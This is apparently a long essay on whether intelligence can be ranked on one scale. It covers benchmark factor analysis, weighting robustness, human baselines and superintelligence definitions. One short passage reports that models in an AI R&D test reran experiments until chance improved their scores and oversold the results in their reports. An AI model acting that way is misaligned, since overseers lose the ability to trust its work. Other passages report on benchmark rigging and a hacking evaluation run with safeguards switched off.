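In some sets of tests, no single factor dominates. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, ran 192 models on eight safety benchmarks and looked for factors among the 134 models with complete results. A single factor explained 47 percent of the variation and fitted poorly, while three explained 77 percent. They called the three factors refusal strictness, truthfulness, and contextual harm, and based the last on a benchmark of harmful requests and one about health.

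Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse harmless requests that looked harmful, so two of the refusal benchmarks had correlations of about −0.7 with a benchmark that rewards answering such requests. Truthfulness was almost unrelated to refusal strictness, with a correlation of 0.01.

Weights matter far more when tests are negatively correlated. Suppose one designer counts the first of two tests double and another counts the second double. If scores follow bell curves, the designers will rank about 9 percent of pairs of test-takers in opposite orders when the tests correlate at 0.7, and about 43 percent when they correlate at −0.7.

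These benchmarks mostly measure how a model tends to respond rather than what it can do, so they aren't evidence against a general factor in ability. They show that factor analysis doesn't produce a dominant factor from every dataset. The positive correlations among capability benchmarks reflect something about the models and the tests.

### People on the AI scale

In *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone*, the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab tried to place people on the same scale as AI models. The lab used the one-axis method of Ho and colleagues and entered groups of people as if they were AI models, with scores taken from published studies. The groups ranged from average people, through educated people working outside their own field ("skilled generalists"), to experts and top performers.

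With all 38 benchmarks, the average person ranked as more capable than the experts because researchers had tested the groups on different things. Average people had mostly taken tests designed to be easy for people and hard for AI, such as SimpleBench, where they scored 84 percent. Skilled generalists had mostly taken hard technical tests such as GPQA Diamond, where they scored 22 percent, slightly worse than guessing. Because the scale measures difficulty by how much AI models struggle, common sense raised average people's ratings a great deal.

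Filling in the missing scores helped only partly. The lab assumed that generalists and experts would get full marks on any test where average people scored above 90 percent. Most of the expert groups then moved back above the average person, but the average person still ranked implausibly high. The lab suspects that this remaining problem also comes from missing data, since average people had taken few of the hard tests.

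Even with complete data, a scale with one ability would fit people and AI models poorly. On such a scale, whoever has more ability should do better on every benchmark, apart from chance. But most people do well on abstract puzzles and badly on expert science questions, while many AI models do the reverse. An ability score high enough to explain a person's puzzle results would be too high to explain their science results.

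The lab first tried to solve this by dropping eight benchmarks that people find easy, including SimpleBench and ARC-AGI. The groups then fell into the expected order, with experts level with Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 a little higher, and top performers well above both. But dropping the tests on which people do best gives the abilities they measure a weight of zero, so the lab limits its claim that AI models passed experts in 2025 to technical and scientific benchmarks.

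### Four axes

In late summer 2026, the lab brought back the dropped benchmarks and replaced the single ability with four. Each AI model and each of nine groups of people gets a score for each ability. The calculation also estimates how much each benchmark depends on each ability, and it lets strength in one ability make up for weakness in another. The researchers named the abilities afterwards, based on which benchmarks depended most on each one.

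| Axis | Benchmarks that define it | Best AI models compared with people, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | Abstract and visual puzzles, such as ARC-AGI-2 | Probably above average people, about level with skilled generalists, below experts |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | Expert chemistry and biology questions, hard mathematics | Above every group |
| Agentic capabilities | Long tasks, such as software projects and freelance work | About level with skilled generalists |
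| Legacy question answering | Older reading and common-sense tests | Below people, but no leading model has taken the tests that define this axis |

The science result partly reflects what the tests measure. On a chemistry test in their own field, experts scored 43 percent and the best model scored 81 percent. The lab thinks this reflects a model's recall of facts across a whole field more than its ability to do research.

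Four axes predict scores much better than one. The lab estimated how much probability each version would give to each score it hadn't seen, and added up the logarithms of these probabilities. The four-axis version's total was about 1,000 higher than the one-axis version's, with a standard error of 33, and 191 higher than the three-axis version's. This is strong evidence against a single axis for the whole set of test-takers. But groups of people supply only about 50 of the scores, so much of the improvement probably comes from predicting AI models' scores better.

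The position of people on the axes is much less certain. Only 6 percent of test-taker and benchmark pairs have a score, and the average test-taker has about six scores. Repeated runs on the data alone produced two different sets of axes. The researchers therefore assumed that experts are at least as good as skilled generalists on every axis, and that each new release in a family of AI models is likely to improve on the last. These assumptions made the runs agree on the axes, but they mean that the sensible order of the human groups is no longer a finding.

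Even then, four of the ten runs placed people differently from the other six. In those four, the best AI models were close to passing every group of people on long tasks but hadn't yet passed average people on abstract puzzles. The two sets of runs fit the scores equally well, so the index can't show whether AI had passed average people on these puzzles by August 2026.

Better human data would help. The average person's score on one visual benchmark comes from three volunteers, and the skilled generalists' score on a set of hard mathematics problems comes from a single computer science student who didn't especially like mathematics.

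### The same test can measure different things

Even with four axes, the comparison assumes that a benchmark measures the same ability in people and machines. Haznitrama and colleagues found reasons to doubt this. One of their tests hides tokens in boxes, and the player has to find them without reopening boxes unnecessarily. People mainly had trouble remembering which boxes they had opened, and they scored 98 percent when they could see a record of their moves. The AI models always had such a record, but several still failed when the boxes appeared as pictures. On one version, GPT-5's score rose from 63 to 99 percent when the researchers added a text description that contained no information beyond what was in the picture.

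Raven's matrices show a similar difference. People averaged 81 percent on the picture puzzles in an earlier study, but nine people who tried a version made of letters and symbols averaged about 44 percent. AI models generally did better with text, as Khoja and Hiscott also found. The models' scores on the picture version had almost no correlation with their average on standard benchmarks. On a shared scale, a machine's poor vision and a person's poor reasoning could therefore appear as the same weakness.

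The mismatch between AI systems and people may be shrinking. Haznitrama and colleagues compared which conditions were hard for each model with which were hard for people. The typical correlation between two people was 0.79. GPT-5's correlation with people was 0.72 and Gemini 3 Pro's was 0.79, while those of the other eight models were close to zero or negative. Ten models and eleven people are too few to establish a trend, but if newer models resemble those two, people and machines will fit on a shared scale better than they do now.

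## When do defensible weightings reverse a ranking?

Once the domains and units are fixed, weights can reverse the ranking of two minds only if each scores higher than the other in at least one domain. Giving nearly all the weight to one of those domains then puts the mind that leads in it first. If one mind dominates the other, scoring at least as high in every domain and higher in at least one, it ranks first under any set of positive weights, because no domain reduces its lead.

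Mind A scores 8 in language and 2 in spatial tasks, and mind B scores 4 and 5. If language has weight w and spatial tasks have weight 1 − w, A's total is 8w + 2(1 − w) = 2 + 6w, and B's is 4w + 5(1 − w) = 5 − w. A leads if 7w is greater than 3, which means language has more than 3/7 of the weight, or about 43 percent.

Most pairs that are close in ability can therefore change order under some weighting. A reversal matters only if someone could defend the weights that produce it. A language weight of 40 percent, which puts B first, seems as reasonable as 50 percent, but a weight of 1 percent would be hard to justify in a measure of general intelligence.

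### How much weight has to move

Economists have studied this problem in composite indices such as the Human Development Index (HDI), a United Nations measure that averaged each country's scores for health, education and income. Foster, McGillivray and Seth (2009), in *Rank Robustness of Composite Indices*, start from an index's own weights and in effect ask what share of the total weight a critic could redistribute at will without reversing the order of two countries. The answer is

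robustness = lead ÷ (lead + largest deficit)

The lead is the difference between the two totals under the original weights. The largest deficit is the widest margin by which the leader trails in any one domain.

With equal weights, A leads B by 0.5 overall and trails by 3 in spatial tasks, so the robustness is 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 3) = 1/7. Moving a seventh of the weight to spatial tasks leaves language with 6/7 × 1/2 = 3/7, which is the threshold found above. The table adds mind C (1 and 3) and three pairs of countries from the HDI for 2004.

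| Pair | Lead | Largest deficit | Weight a critic can redistribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.5 | 3 | 14% |
| A over C | 3 | 1 | 75% |
| B over C | 2.5 | none | 100% |
| Ireland over Canada | 0.006 | 0.037 | 14% |
| Iceland over the United States | 0.012 | 0.031 | 28% |
| Australia over Sweden | 0.006 | none | 100% |

Ireland led Canada in the total by the same margin as Australia led Sweden. But Canada was well ahead of Ireland in health, while Australia was ahead of Sweden in all three domains. The size of a lead in the total is therefore a poor guide to whether other weights would reverse it.

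Another method is to agree on limits for the weights. Seth and McGillivray (2018), in *Composite indices, alternative weights, and comparison robustness*, assume that people can agree on a minimum and maximum weight for each component even if they can't agree on exact numbers. Suppose everyone accepts that language and spatial tasks should each get between 1/3 and 2/3 of the weight. A leads when language gets between 3/7 and 2/3 of the weight, which is 71 percent of the accepted range, and B leads in the other 29 percent.

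These shares depend on how one counts weightings. Under the same limits, a point of language is worth between half a point and two points of spatial skill, and A leads whenever this exchange rate is above three quarters. If one spreads the possibilities evenly over the exchange rate instead of over the weights, A leads in 83 percent of them. It is therefore better to report the threshold along with the share. With three or more domains there is no single threshold, but a computer can draw many weightings at random from the accepted range and count how often each mind comes first.

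### How common dominance is

In the 2004 Human Development Index, 69.8 percent of the 15,576 pairs of countries kept their order under every possible weighting, and 91.8 percent did when only a quarter of the weight could be redistributed. Among the ten highest-ranked countries, only 4 of the 45 pairs kept their order under every weighting, and 21 did under the quarter limit. These countries had similar totals, so small differences in a single domain could reverse their order.

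Dominance is common in the HDI because richer countries also tend to have healthier and better-educated people. If the three domains were unrelated, one country would be ahead in all of them in only 25 percent of pairs. With ten unrelated domains, the figure would be about 0.2 percent. In *Composite Indices*, Foster, McGillivray and Seth derive links between how correlated an index's components are and how many of its rankings stay the same under other weights. They also consider the drawback of high correlation, which is redundancy. If the components always agree, the rankings are very stable, but one component would do almost as well as all of them.

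Dominance also becomes rarer as the list of domains becomes more detailed, because a mind that is ahead in a domain as a whole may trail in some of its parts. Splitting a domain can't create dominance, since a mind that is ahead in every part is already ahead in the whole.

GPT-5 scores at least as high as GPT-4 in all ten domains listed by Hendrycks and colleagues, so no weighting of those domains can put GPT-4 ahead. The two models tie only if all the weight goes to the three domains in which their scores are equal (memory storage, memory retrieval and speed). GPT-4 could still have been better at some narrower task, because each domain score combines several tests.

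### Early evidence from AI benchmarks

Models that are closer in ability change places much more easily. *The Benchmark Lottery* (Dehghani, Tay and colleagues, 2021) used the scores of about 55 models on the eight SuperGLUE language tasks to recalculate their ranking for different selections of tasks. The 70 possible sets of four tasks produced six different winners, and almost 60 of the sets differed on the top three.

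"The Benchmark Lottery" reports the same problem on other benchmarks. On a set of 19 image tasks, different models ranked first on ordinary photographs, on specialized images such as medical scans, and on the structure of scenes. On Long Range Arena, which tests how well models handle long inputs, leaving out a single task changed the winner in two of the four cases listed. These models are now very old, and leaving out a task is an extreme change, since it reduces the task's weight to zero. But a benchmark's designers could plausibly have made any of these selections.

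Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, used an algorithm to search for the combination of task weights that most disturbed the overall ranking. To vary the weights, they imagined replacing some of a task's correct answers with random ones. This shrinks the gaps between models on that task without changing their expected order, so it has the same effect on an average as giving the task less weight. A task could lose 99 percent of its influence, and in some benchmarks even more.

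| Benchmark | Disagreement among tasks (0 to 1) | Pairs of models reversed | Largest move by one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SuperGLUE (28 models) | 0.13 | 12% | 9 places |
| GLUE (87 models) | 0.16 | 11% | 62 places |
| Open LLM Leaderboard (100 models) | 0.82 | 54% | 85 places |

Across the benchmarks studied, disagreement among tasks correlated at 0.96 with the share of pairs reversed. Two of the benchmarks are artificial, one made of identical tasks and one of random scores, and including them probably strengthens the correlation. The trade-off still makes sense because, as in the HDI, tasks that rank models differently provide more information but also make the total depend more on the weights.

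These figures describe the worst weights the algorithm could find, and few people would defend making one task count a hundred times less than another. A milder test, more relevant to defensible weightings, required every task to keep at least half of its influence. The algorithm could still reverse 13 percent of the pairs on the Open LLM Leaderboard and move one model 45 places. That benchmark combined tasks as different as common sense and mathematics. The test also included only the top 100 of its thousands of models, so many of the totals were probably close.

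### Leading models in 2026

Published indices provide a more natural test, because their designers chose the tests and weights for their own reasons. In January, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models, replaced version 3.0 of its Intelligence Index with a version that gave equal weight to four categories: agents, programming, scientific reasoning and general tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 ranked below Gemini 3 Pro on the old version and above it on the new one. On the old version, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 both scored 73 and Opus 4.5 scored 70, according to Aigazine. On the new one, GPT-5.2 scored 50, Opus 4.5 scored 49 and Gemini 3 Pro scored 48, according to The Decoder.

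By September, agents and general tasks each had 30 percent of the weight, and coding and scientific reasoning each had 20 percent. The company also gave more weight to tests with private questions or answers, because developers can't train for them as easily. That is a good reason to give a test more weight, but it is unrelated to how much the tested skill contributes to intelligence.

The table compares these results with the Epoch Capabilities Index, whose weights are inferred from the scores. It covers the pairs of leading models that can be compared on at least two of these indices or versions.

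| Pair | Results | Order |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 | 73 to 70, then 48 to 49 | Reversed |
| GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 | 73 to 70, then 50 to 49 | Unchanged |
| GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro | 73 to 73, then 50 to 48 | Tie broken |
| GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 | Epoch: 166 to 164; Artificial Analysis: Fable 5.1 ahead, then 53 to 53 | Reversed |
| GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol | About level, then Astra ahead by 4, then by 6 | Tie broken |
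| Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol | Fable 5.1 ahead by at least 4, then by 6 | Unchanged |

Two of the six pairs changed order, and both had gaps of only a few points. Six pairs are too few to estimate how often reversals occur, especially since several share a model. Artificial Analysis corrected some of its grading when it changed the tests, so weights and tests may not explain every change. The first comparison of Astra and Sol comes from OODA Loop's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis benchmarks*.

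Scores on individual tests show why some pairs of models change order more easily than others when the weights change. In September, Artificial Analysis replaced two tests that together made up 15 percent of the index, and Fable 5.1's lead over Astra became a tie. Astra scored 59.1 percent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of difficult computer tasks, and Fable 5.1 scored 52.0. On GDP.pdf, which tests reasoning about long documents, Astra scored 33.2 and Fable 5.1 scored 26.2. Each test has 10 percent of the weight, so together they give Astra an advantage of about 1.4 points. Both totals round to 53, which means they differ by less than one point, so Fable 5.1 would lead without these two tests. But Fable 5.1 does better on long office projects and scientific programming, so giving those less weight would favour Astra.

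Fable 5.1 doesn't beat GPT-5.6 Sol on every test either, because Sol scored higher on GDP.pdf, with 28.2 percent, but Fable 5.1 leads by 6 points overall. If the other tests kept their relative weights, GDP.pdf would need more than about three quarters of the total weight for Sol to overtake Fable 5.1. Hardly anyone would accept that weighting in a measure of general ability. Fable 5.1's lead over Sol is therefore fairly secure, whereas its order relative to Astra depends on which office and computer tasks one prefers.

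### Changing the scores instead of the weights

A model can also overtake another because its developer trained it on the test questions. Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues calculated how many tasks a developer would have to train a model on for it to rank first, in *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (May 2026). They assumed that this training raises the model's score on each of those tasks to 100 percent and changes nothing else. The table gives the median number of tasks across the models in each benchmark.

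| Aggregation rule | MMLU (57 subjects, 22 models) | BIG-Bench Hard (24 tasks, 4,507 models) |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 16 | 13 |
| Median score | 23 | 12 |
| Majority of tasks against every rival | 29 | 12 |
| Average win rate | 44.5 | 22 |

The average score is fairly easy to manipulate, because a developer can focus on the tasks where the model does worst, which have the most points to gain. A win rate is the share of models that a model matches or beats on a task. A large gain on one task raises the win rate only if the model catches or passes more rivals, so a typical model has to improve on most of the benchmark.

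Models already near the top need to train on fewer subjects to reach first place. Under the average score, 14 percent of the models on MMLU could reach it with five subjects or fewer, compared with 5 percent under the win rate. On BIG-Bench Hard, which had thousands of models, the figures were about 1 percent and 0.5 percent.

These numbers overstate the danger, since leaked questions may raise a score only partly and can make a model worse at other tasks. Resistance to manipulation is also only one reason to choose a rule. A model's win rate depends on which other models it is compared with. Partly for that reason, HELM, a project that evaluates language models, switched one of its rankings from win rates to average scores in 2025.

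### Apes, children and a chimpanzee with a good memory

The same reasoning applies to animals. In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (2007), Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same tests to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged about two and a half. Physical tests covered space, quantities and causes, and social tests covered skills such as learning from others and following a gaze.

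| Group | Physical tests | Social tests |
|---|---|---|
| Children | 68% | 74% |
| Chimpanzees | 68% | 36% |
| Orangutans | 59% | 33% |

On these two scores, children dominate both kinds of ape, and chimpanzees dominate orangutans, so no positive weights change the order. The weights do affect how far ahead the children are. Children lead chimpanzees by 19 points if both domains count equally, but by less than 4 if the physical tests get 90 percent of the weight.

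This result depends on the choice of tests. A more detailed list might include physical tasks at which chimpanzees did better. The social tests also involved human experimenters, so only the children were dealing with their own species. Tests with chimpanzee partners might have produced a smaller gap.

One well-known experiment seemed to show that a chimpanzee could beat adult humans at a mental skill. Sana Inoue and Tetsuro Matsuzawa (2007), in *Working Memory of Numerals in Chimpanzees*, showed numerals scattered across a screen, covered them, and had the test-taker touch their positions in numerical order. When five numerals appeared for about a fifth of a second, a young chimpanzee called Ayumu got about 80 percent of trials right, while university students got about 40 percent. If this skill counted as a domain, humans would no longer score at least as high as chimpanzees in every domain,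 and a large enough weight on it could put Ayumu first.

But Ayumu had practised much more than the students. Alan Silberberg and David Kearns reported in 2009 that people who practised could match his accuracy, and in 2010 Peter Cook and Margaret Wilson found that two students did substantially better than he had. Ayumu therefore remains an apparent exception to human dominance if the domain measures performance with little training, but not if it measures what a mind can do after practice. Whoever weights the domain has to choose between these definitions first.

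### Why dominance needs a limited list

Leike and Hutter proved that no agent dominates another over all computable environments, so even a very long list of tasks would not show that one mind is better than another at everything.

The proof constructs an environment that favours the supposedly dominated agent. If agent Y does better than agent X in any environment, the two must act differently after some history of actions and observations. The new environment first reproduces that history. If the agent then does what X would do, it gets the full reward in every later round, and otherwise it gets nothing. X therefore beats Y in this environment, so Y doesn't dominate X.

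Leike and Hutter call these "buddy environments". They are computable even if X isn't, because the program only has to store a finite history and one action. They also need only a finite number of internal states, so excluding more complicated environments wouldn't help. An agent that always does nothing also has buddy environments, and no agent dominates it.

Dominance can therefore rank minds only if the list of domains is restricted. Choosing the list requires judgment, but less than choosing exact weights. Two people who disagree about whether language matters more than spatial skill can still agree to leave out a test that rewards one arbitrary action forever.

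Adding a domain can end one mind's dominance over another without making the ranking easy to reverse. GPT-5 scored 30 points more than GPT-4 across the ten domains of Hendrycks and colleagues, each worth up to 10 points. Suppose GPT-4 were ahead by 5 points in an eleventh domain. GPT-5 would no longer dominate. But with the original ten domains still weighted equally with one another, GPT-4 would rank first only if the new domain had more than 37.5 percent of the total weight.

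## Does "smarter than human" need a single scale?

People who predict that AI will become smarter than humans may mean that it will do better in nearly every domain, that it will have a higher total score, or that its intelligence will grow at a certain rate. Each claim needs a different kind of measurement, and an objection that refutes one may not refute another.

### What each claim requires

*The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010) starts from the statistician I. J. Good's 1965 definition of an ultraintelligent machine as one that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Nick Bostrom's definition in *Superintelligence* (2014) is slightly weaker, requiring the machine to greatly exceed human performance in virtually all domains of interest.

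Neither definition adds scores together. A machine that outscored the best person in every domain would rank first under any positive weights. But both definitions need a list of domains and a human standard. Good set the standard as high as possible, while many published comparisons use a lower one. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model surpassed the human baseline in unfamiliar game-like environments, because it used fewer actions than the median person on 96 percent of levels. The result is impressive, but the median is a lower standard than Good's, since about half of the people tested also match or beat it on any given level.

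Bostrom's "virtually" allows exceptions, so what counts as one domain matters again. Suppose an AI leads people in nine of ten domains, or 90 percent, and trails only in long-term memory. If someone divides long-term memory into five domains, and the AI trails in all of them, it leads in only 9 of 14, or 64 percent. Weighting the exceptions would fix this, but then the definition would need the weights it seemed to avoid. Naming the exceptions, as in "better than any person at everything on this list except long-term memory," is simpler and more informative, and it needs no weights.

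A claim about the total needs weights, units and an aggregation rule, but it can be true even if the AI is worse in some domains. If the AI leads by 10 points in nine domains and trails by 30 in the tenth, its weighted average is higher as long as the tenth domain has less than a quarter of the weight. But a high total doesn't guarantee good results in every domain. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six AI models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met Epoch's standard for employees, including the two models at the top of its capabilities index.

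Claims about growth require even more of the scale. Saying that AI improved more this year than last year compares two gaps, so the scale must have equal intervals. Saying that AI became twice as intelligent also requires a true zero. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad describes the hypothesis as the claim that self-improving machines will quickly become "orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human", which requires both equal intervals and a true zero.

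In *Can intelligence explode?*, Hutter (2012) thought Chalmers had left open what an intelligence explosion could mean. The answer depends on the scale. No agent can score above 1 on the measure Hutter developed with Legg, so an agent that scored 0.6 could never double its score, however much it improved. On a scale without an upper limit, the same improvements might look like an explosion.

### Replies to Kelly

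The computer scientist Ed Felten answered Kelly in *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a post on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. He left open whether intelligence has one dimension or many, but argued that "smarter than humans" is meaningful either way. His example is playing centre field in baseball, which takes several skills, including running, throwing and hitting. Every major league centre fielder is far better at it than Felten, because they all beat him by a wide margin at every one of the skills involved.

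Felten is right that superiority in every dimension needs no single scale. Kelly relies on the same point in his essay on The Technium, where he predicts that no single AI will do everything people do better than they can, just as no single machine today beats an average person at every physical task. That prediction could turn out true or false, so the idea of a machine that beats people at everything must have a meaning. He disagrees with Felten about whether anyone will build one.

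A reader of Felten's post gave the best answer to the baseball analogy, arguing that we know fairly well which skills a centre fielder needs and can measure them objectively, but it isn't clear that we know the component skills of intelligence. The rules of baseball help determine which skills matter, and intelligence has no such rules. Someone therefore has to choose the skills, and people with different purposes choose different ones.

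These lists can differ considerably. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) criticize GDPval for choosing occupations by their share of the economy. They instead chose eleven fields in which they expect the best AI models to have the most impact, including chip design, biology and quantitative trading, and deliberately left out government and real estate. An AI that outperformed everyone in all eleven fields would be superhuman by their list but might still be worse than an ordinary official at running a town.

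This objection weakens as the AI's lead spreads to more domains. If Kan's group and its critics disagree about which fields to include, an AI that leads in every field that either group lists is superhuman by both groups' standards. No system outperforms all others in every possible environment, so the list can't include them all, but it only has to include what the people in the dispute care about.

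### Trade-offs in brains and machines

Kelly also argues that a mind can't be the best at everything, because engineers always face trade-offs. The neuroscientist Erik Hoel similarly compares mental abilities to sliders that mostly pull against each other, so that better attention might mean worse memory. *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive* replies to both, arguing mainly that many limits on human intelligence come from biology. A larger brain needs more energy, produces more heat and has to fit through the birth canal. If neurons in the cortex were much smaller, they would start to fire at random. Evolution also selected brains for survival and reproduction in social groups, so people have many abilities that a machine could do without.

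The essay adds that people who are strong in one ability are usually strong in others, which is the opposite of what Hoel's sliders would suggest. A machine might also be able to switch between ways of thinking. If a good memory interferes with creativity, a machine could use one setting for recall and another for inventing ideas, while a person has to keep the balance they were born with.

Critics can reply that machines face trade-offs too. Chips, electricity and training data are all limited, and Goldfeder and colleagues note that training on several tasks can make a system worse at each. These trade-offs mean that a general machine will be worse at some tasks than a specialized machine with the same resources. But Kelly needs to show that it will be worse at some tasks than a person, and that doesn't follow, because a person has fewer resources and also faces trade-offs. A pocket calculator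 and a large computer both involve compromises, but the computer can still be better at everything the calculator does.

The essay proposes counting only domains of skill that help a mind predict and influence the world. It also compares the machine with humanity as a whole, a much higher standard than Good's cleverest individual. This list of domains suits questions about danger, but according to the essay, we don't know very well which skills belong on it. Critics could also point out that people will have specialized AI tools, and an AI that outperforms unaided people may not outperform people who use such tools. It therefore matters which comparison a definition uses.

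### An intelligence explosion without a measure of intelligence

I. J. Good noticed that designing machines is one of the activities at which an ultraintelligent machine would surpass people. Such a machine could therefore design a better one, which could design a better one still. In the main version of his argument, Chalmers treats intelligence as measurable. He defines superintelligence as intelligence at least as far beyond the most intelligent person's as that person's is beyond a mouse's. Comparing these two gaps requires at least a rough way to measure differences in intelligence.

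Chalmers then restates the argument without assuming one agreed measure of intelligence:

1. Some capacity, G, amplifies itself. Increases in G bring proportionate or larger increases in the ability to create systems with G.
2. People can create systems that have more G than people do.
3. G is correlated with some other capacity, H, that people care about.
4. So, unless something prevents it, G will explode and H will rise with it.

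G might be skill at designing AI systems, and H might be skill at science. The restatement doesn't require a list of all domains or weights for them, so Kelly could be right that intelligence has many dimensions without refuting it.

The critics' best answer is that the word "proportionate" still requires a scale, though only for G. If each generation has 10 percent more G than the last, G reaches about 2.6 times its original level after ten generations and keeps growing. If the gains halve each time, from 10 percent to 5 to 2.5 and so on, every machine improves on its predecessor, but G never exceeds about 1.21 times its original level. The order of the machines is the same in both cases, so a ranking can't show whether there will be an explosion.

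Thorstad thinks that Chalmers and Bostrom give too little support for their assumptions about growth, partly because good ideas tend to become harder to find. The link between G and H is also uncertain, since machines could become much better at designing machines and only slightly better at, say, negotiating. Chalmers's restatement answers the objection that the argument is ill-defined, but its conclusion depends on measurements that philosophers can't supply.

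### Is AI superhuman at AI research?

In *TasteVal*, an early measurement of this kind, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) gave 20 AI models and 24 human experts eight open-ended research tasks, such as choosing training data and making models resist adversarial prompts. The models and experts only designed experiments and interpreted the results, while the same AI agent wrote and ran all the code. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one advanced chip. At least two experts attempted each task, and Jaffe and Sherburn compared the models with the best expert attempt.

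One measure of success, efficiency, compares how much computing a model and the expert need to reach the same score. The other compares their final scores, with zero set at the score of a simple submission that takes no research skill.

| | Efficiency | Final result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 | 1.14 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72 | 1.09 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 | 1.13 |
| Claude Opus 5.0 | 1.29 | 1.11 |
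| Best expert attempts | 1 | 1 |

An efficiency of 2.3 means that if the expert needed 40 hours of computing to reach a score, Opus 5.5 needed about 17. Its final results were only 14 percent better than the expert's. Fable 5.1 ranks second of the four models by efficiency and last by final result. All four are ahead of the experts on both measures, though only Opus 5.5's lead is too large to be explained by chance. The choice of measure therefore affects the order of the models more than the comparison with people.

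The choice of measure affects the growth rate most of all. Efficiency doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled about every 3 months since. Final results have doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period, with no clear acceleration. Both measures come from the same attempts at the same tasks, so even within this narrow field there is no single rate at which AI is getting better at research.

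TasteVal covers only part of research, because Jaffe and Sherburn chose the problems and provided a quick, reliable score. When they withheld the score from Opus 5.0 on four tasks, its efficiency fell from 1.12 to 0.54. Four tasks are too few to rule out chance, however, and the experts had been able to see their scores. Jaffe and Sherburn also had an AI model judge the novelty of 540 of the models' final submissions. It found no new inventions among these or among the experts' submissions, so this result doesn't distinguish the models from people.

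AI models do worse at judging which research is worth doing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models to pick the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Claude Fable 5, the best model, agreed with experienced researchers on 60 percent of 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77 percent for other researchers. Guessing would give 50 percent, and the margin of error for each model is about 10 points. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the best models on general tests of AI agents.

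This test has a ceiling because it treats researchers' opinions as the correct answers. A model with better judgement than the researchers would lose points whenever it disagreed with them, so the test can show that models haven't reached the human level, but not that they have passed it. In a discussion of *TASTE* on LessWrong, one of its creators distinguished judgement in research with clear results from judgement in research that is hard to check, and judgement about safety from judgement about capabilities. Each distinction could divide AI research into further domains.

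AI models are also weak at inventing new methods. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of chip time to develop a new training technique. The test compared their techniques with one that people had recently published and the models had never seen. Sol's achieved 35 percent of the human technique's gains, or 15 percent after accounting for how much it slowed training. Fable 5's brought no improvement. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until they got better scores by chance, and their reports oversold the results. Two newer models that had probably learned about the human technique in training still fell short of it.

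So Opus 5.5 is superhuman at designing experiments for small problems with a clear score, at least compared with these experts. The evidence doesn't support calling current models superhuman at AI research as a whole, if that includes choosing good projects and inventing methods. But Baig's group and Owen and Bye reported results for other models, so Opus 5.5 might do better on their tests.

Judging whether a model's total research ability exceeds an expert's requires combining its scores, and the way research works may help determine how. Suppose progress is proportional to the share of chosen projects that are worth pursuing times the speed of the experiments. An AI that runs experiments 2.3 times as fast as people but picks worthwhile projects half as often would still make progress 15 percent faster. If it picked them a third as often, it would be 23 percent slower. A laboratory could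 also let people choose the projects and AI design the experiments. It would then get the full benefit of faster experiments without needing an AI that was better than experts at research overall.

### Questions that need only a threshold

Many practical decisions depend on whether an AI can do something specific. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) assesses biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement separately, using thresholds such as High and Critical. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon would need safeguards even if it were bad at everything else, so a total score would be of little use here.

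Some thresholds don't require a comparison with people either. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested whether models could break into a realistic company network in which nobody had deliberately planted a way in. Both models succeeded after the institute switched off their safeguards against hacking, according to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Companies that defend such networks need to know that models can do this, whether or not the models are smarter than human hackers. An employer likewise needs to know whether a model meets the standard for a particular job, which is what Hong tested.

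Someone still has to choose the tests and set the thresholds. Separate thresholds can also miss dangers that come from a combination of skills. A model might be slightly too weak at hacking to break into a bank and slightly too weak at persuasion to trick an employee into letting it in, but succeed by using both. Testing the whole task solves this problem without requiring weights for hacking and persuasion in general.

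Forecasts of how quickly AI will improve can't rely on thresholds alone. The AI Futures Model, for example, simulates how AI progress might speed up as AI takes over more research. Jaffe and Sherburn put their efficiency trend into this model, assuming that the skills they didn't measure, such as choosing problems, improve just as fast. The share of simulations in which better research judgement alone keeps progress accelerating rose from 51 to 88 percent. They call this a naive extrapolation. It also depends on the intervals of the Epoch index, because it measures general capability in points on that index.
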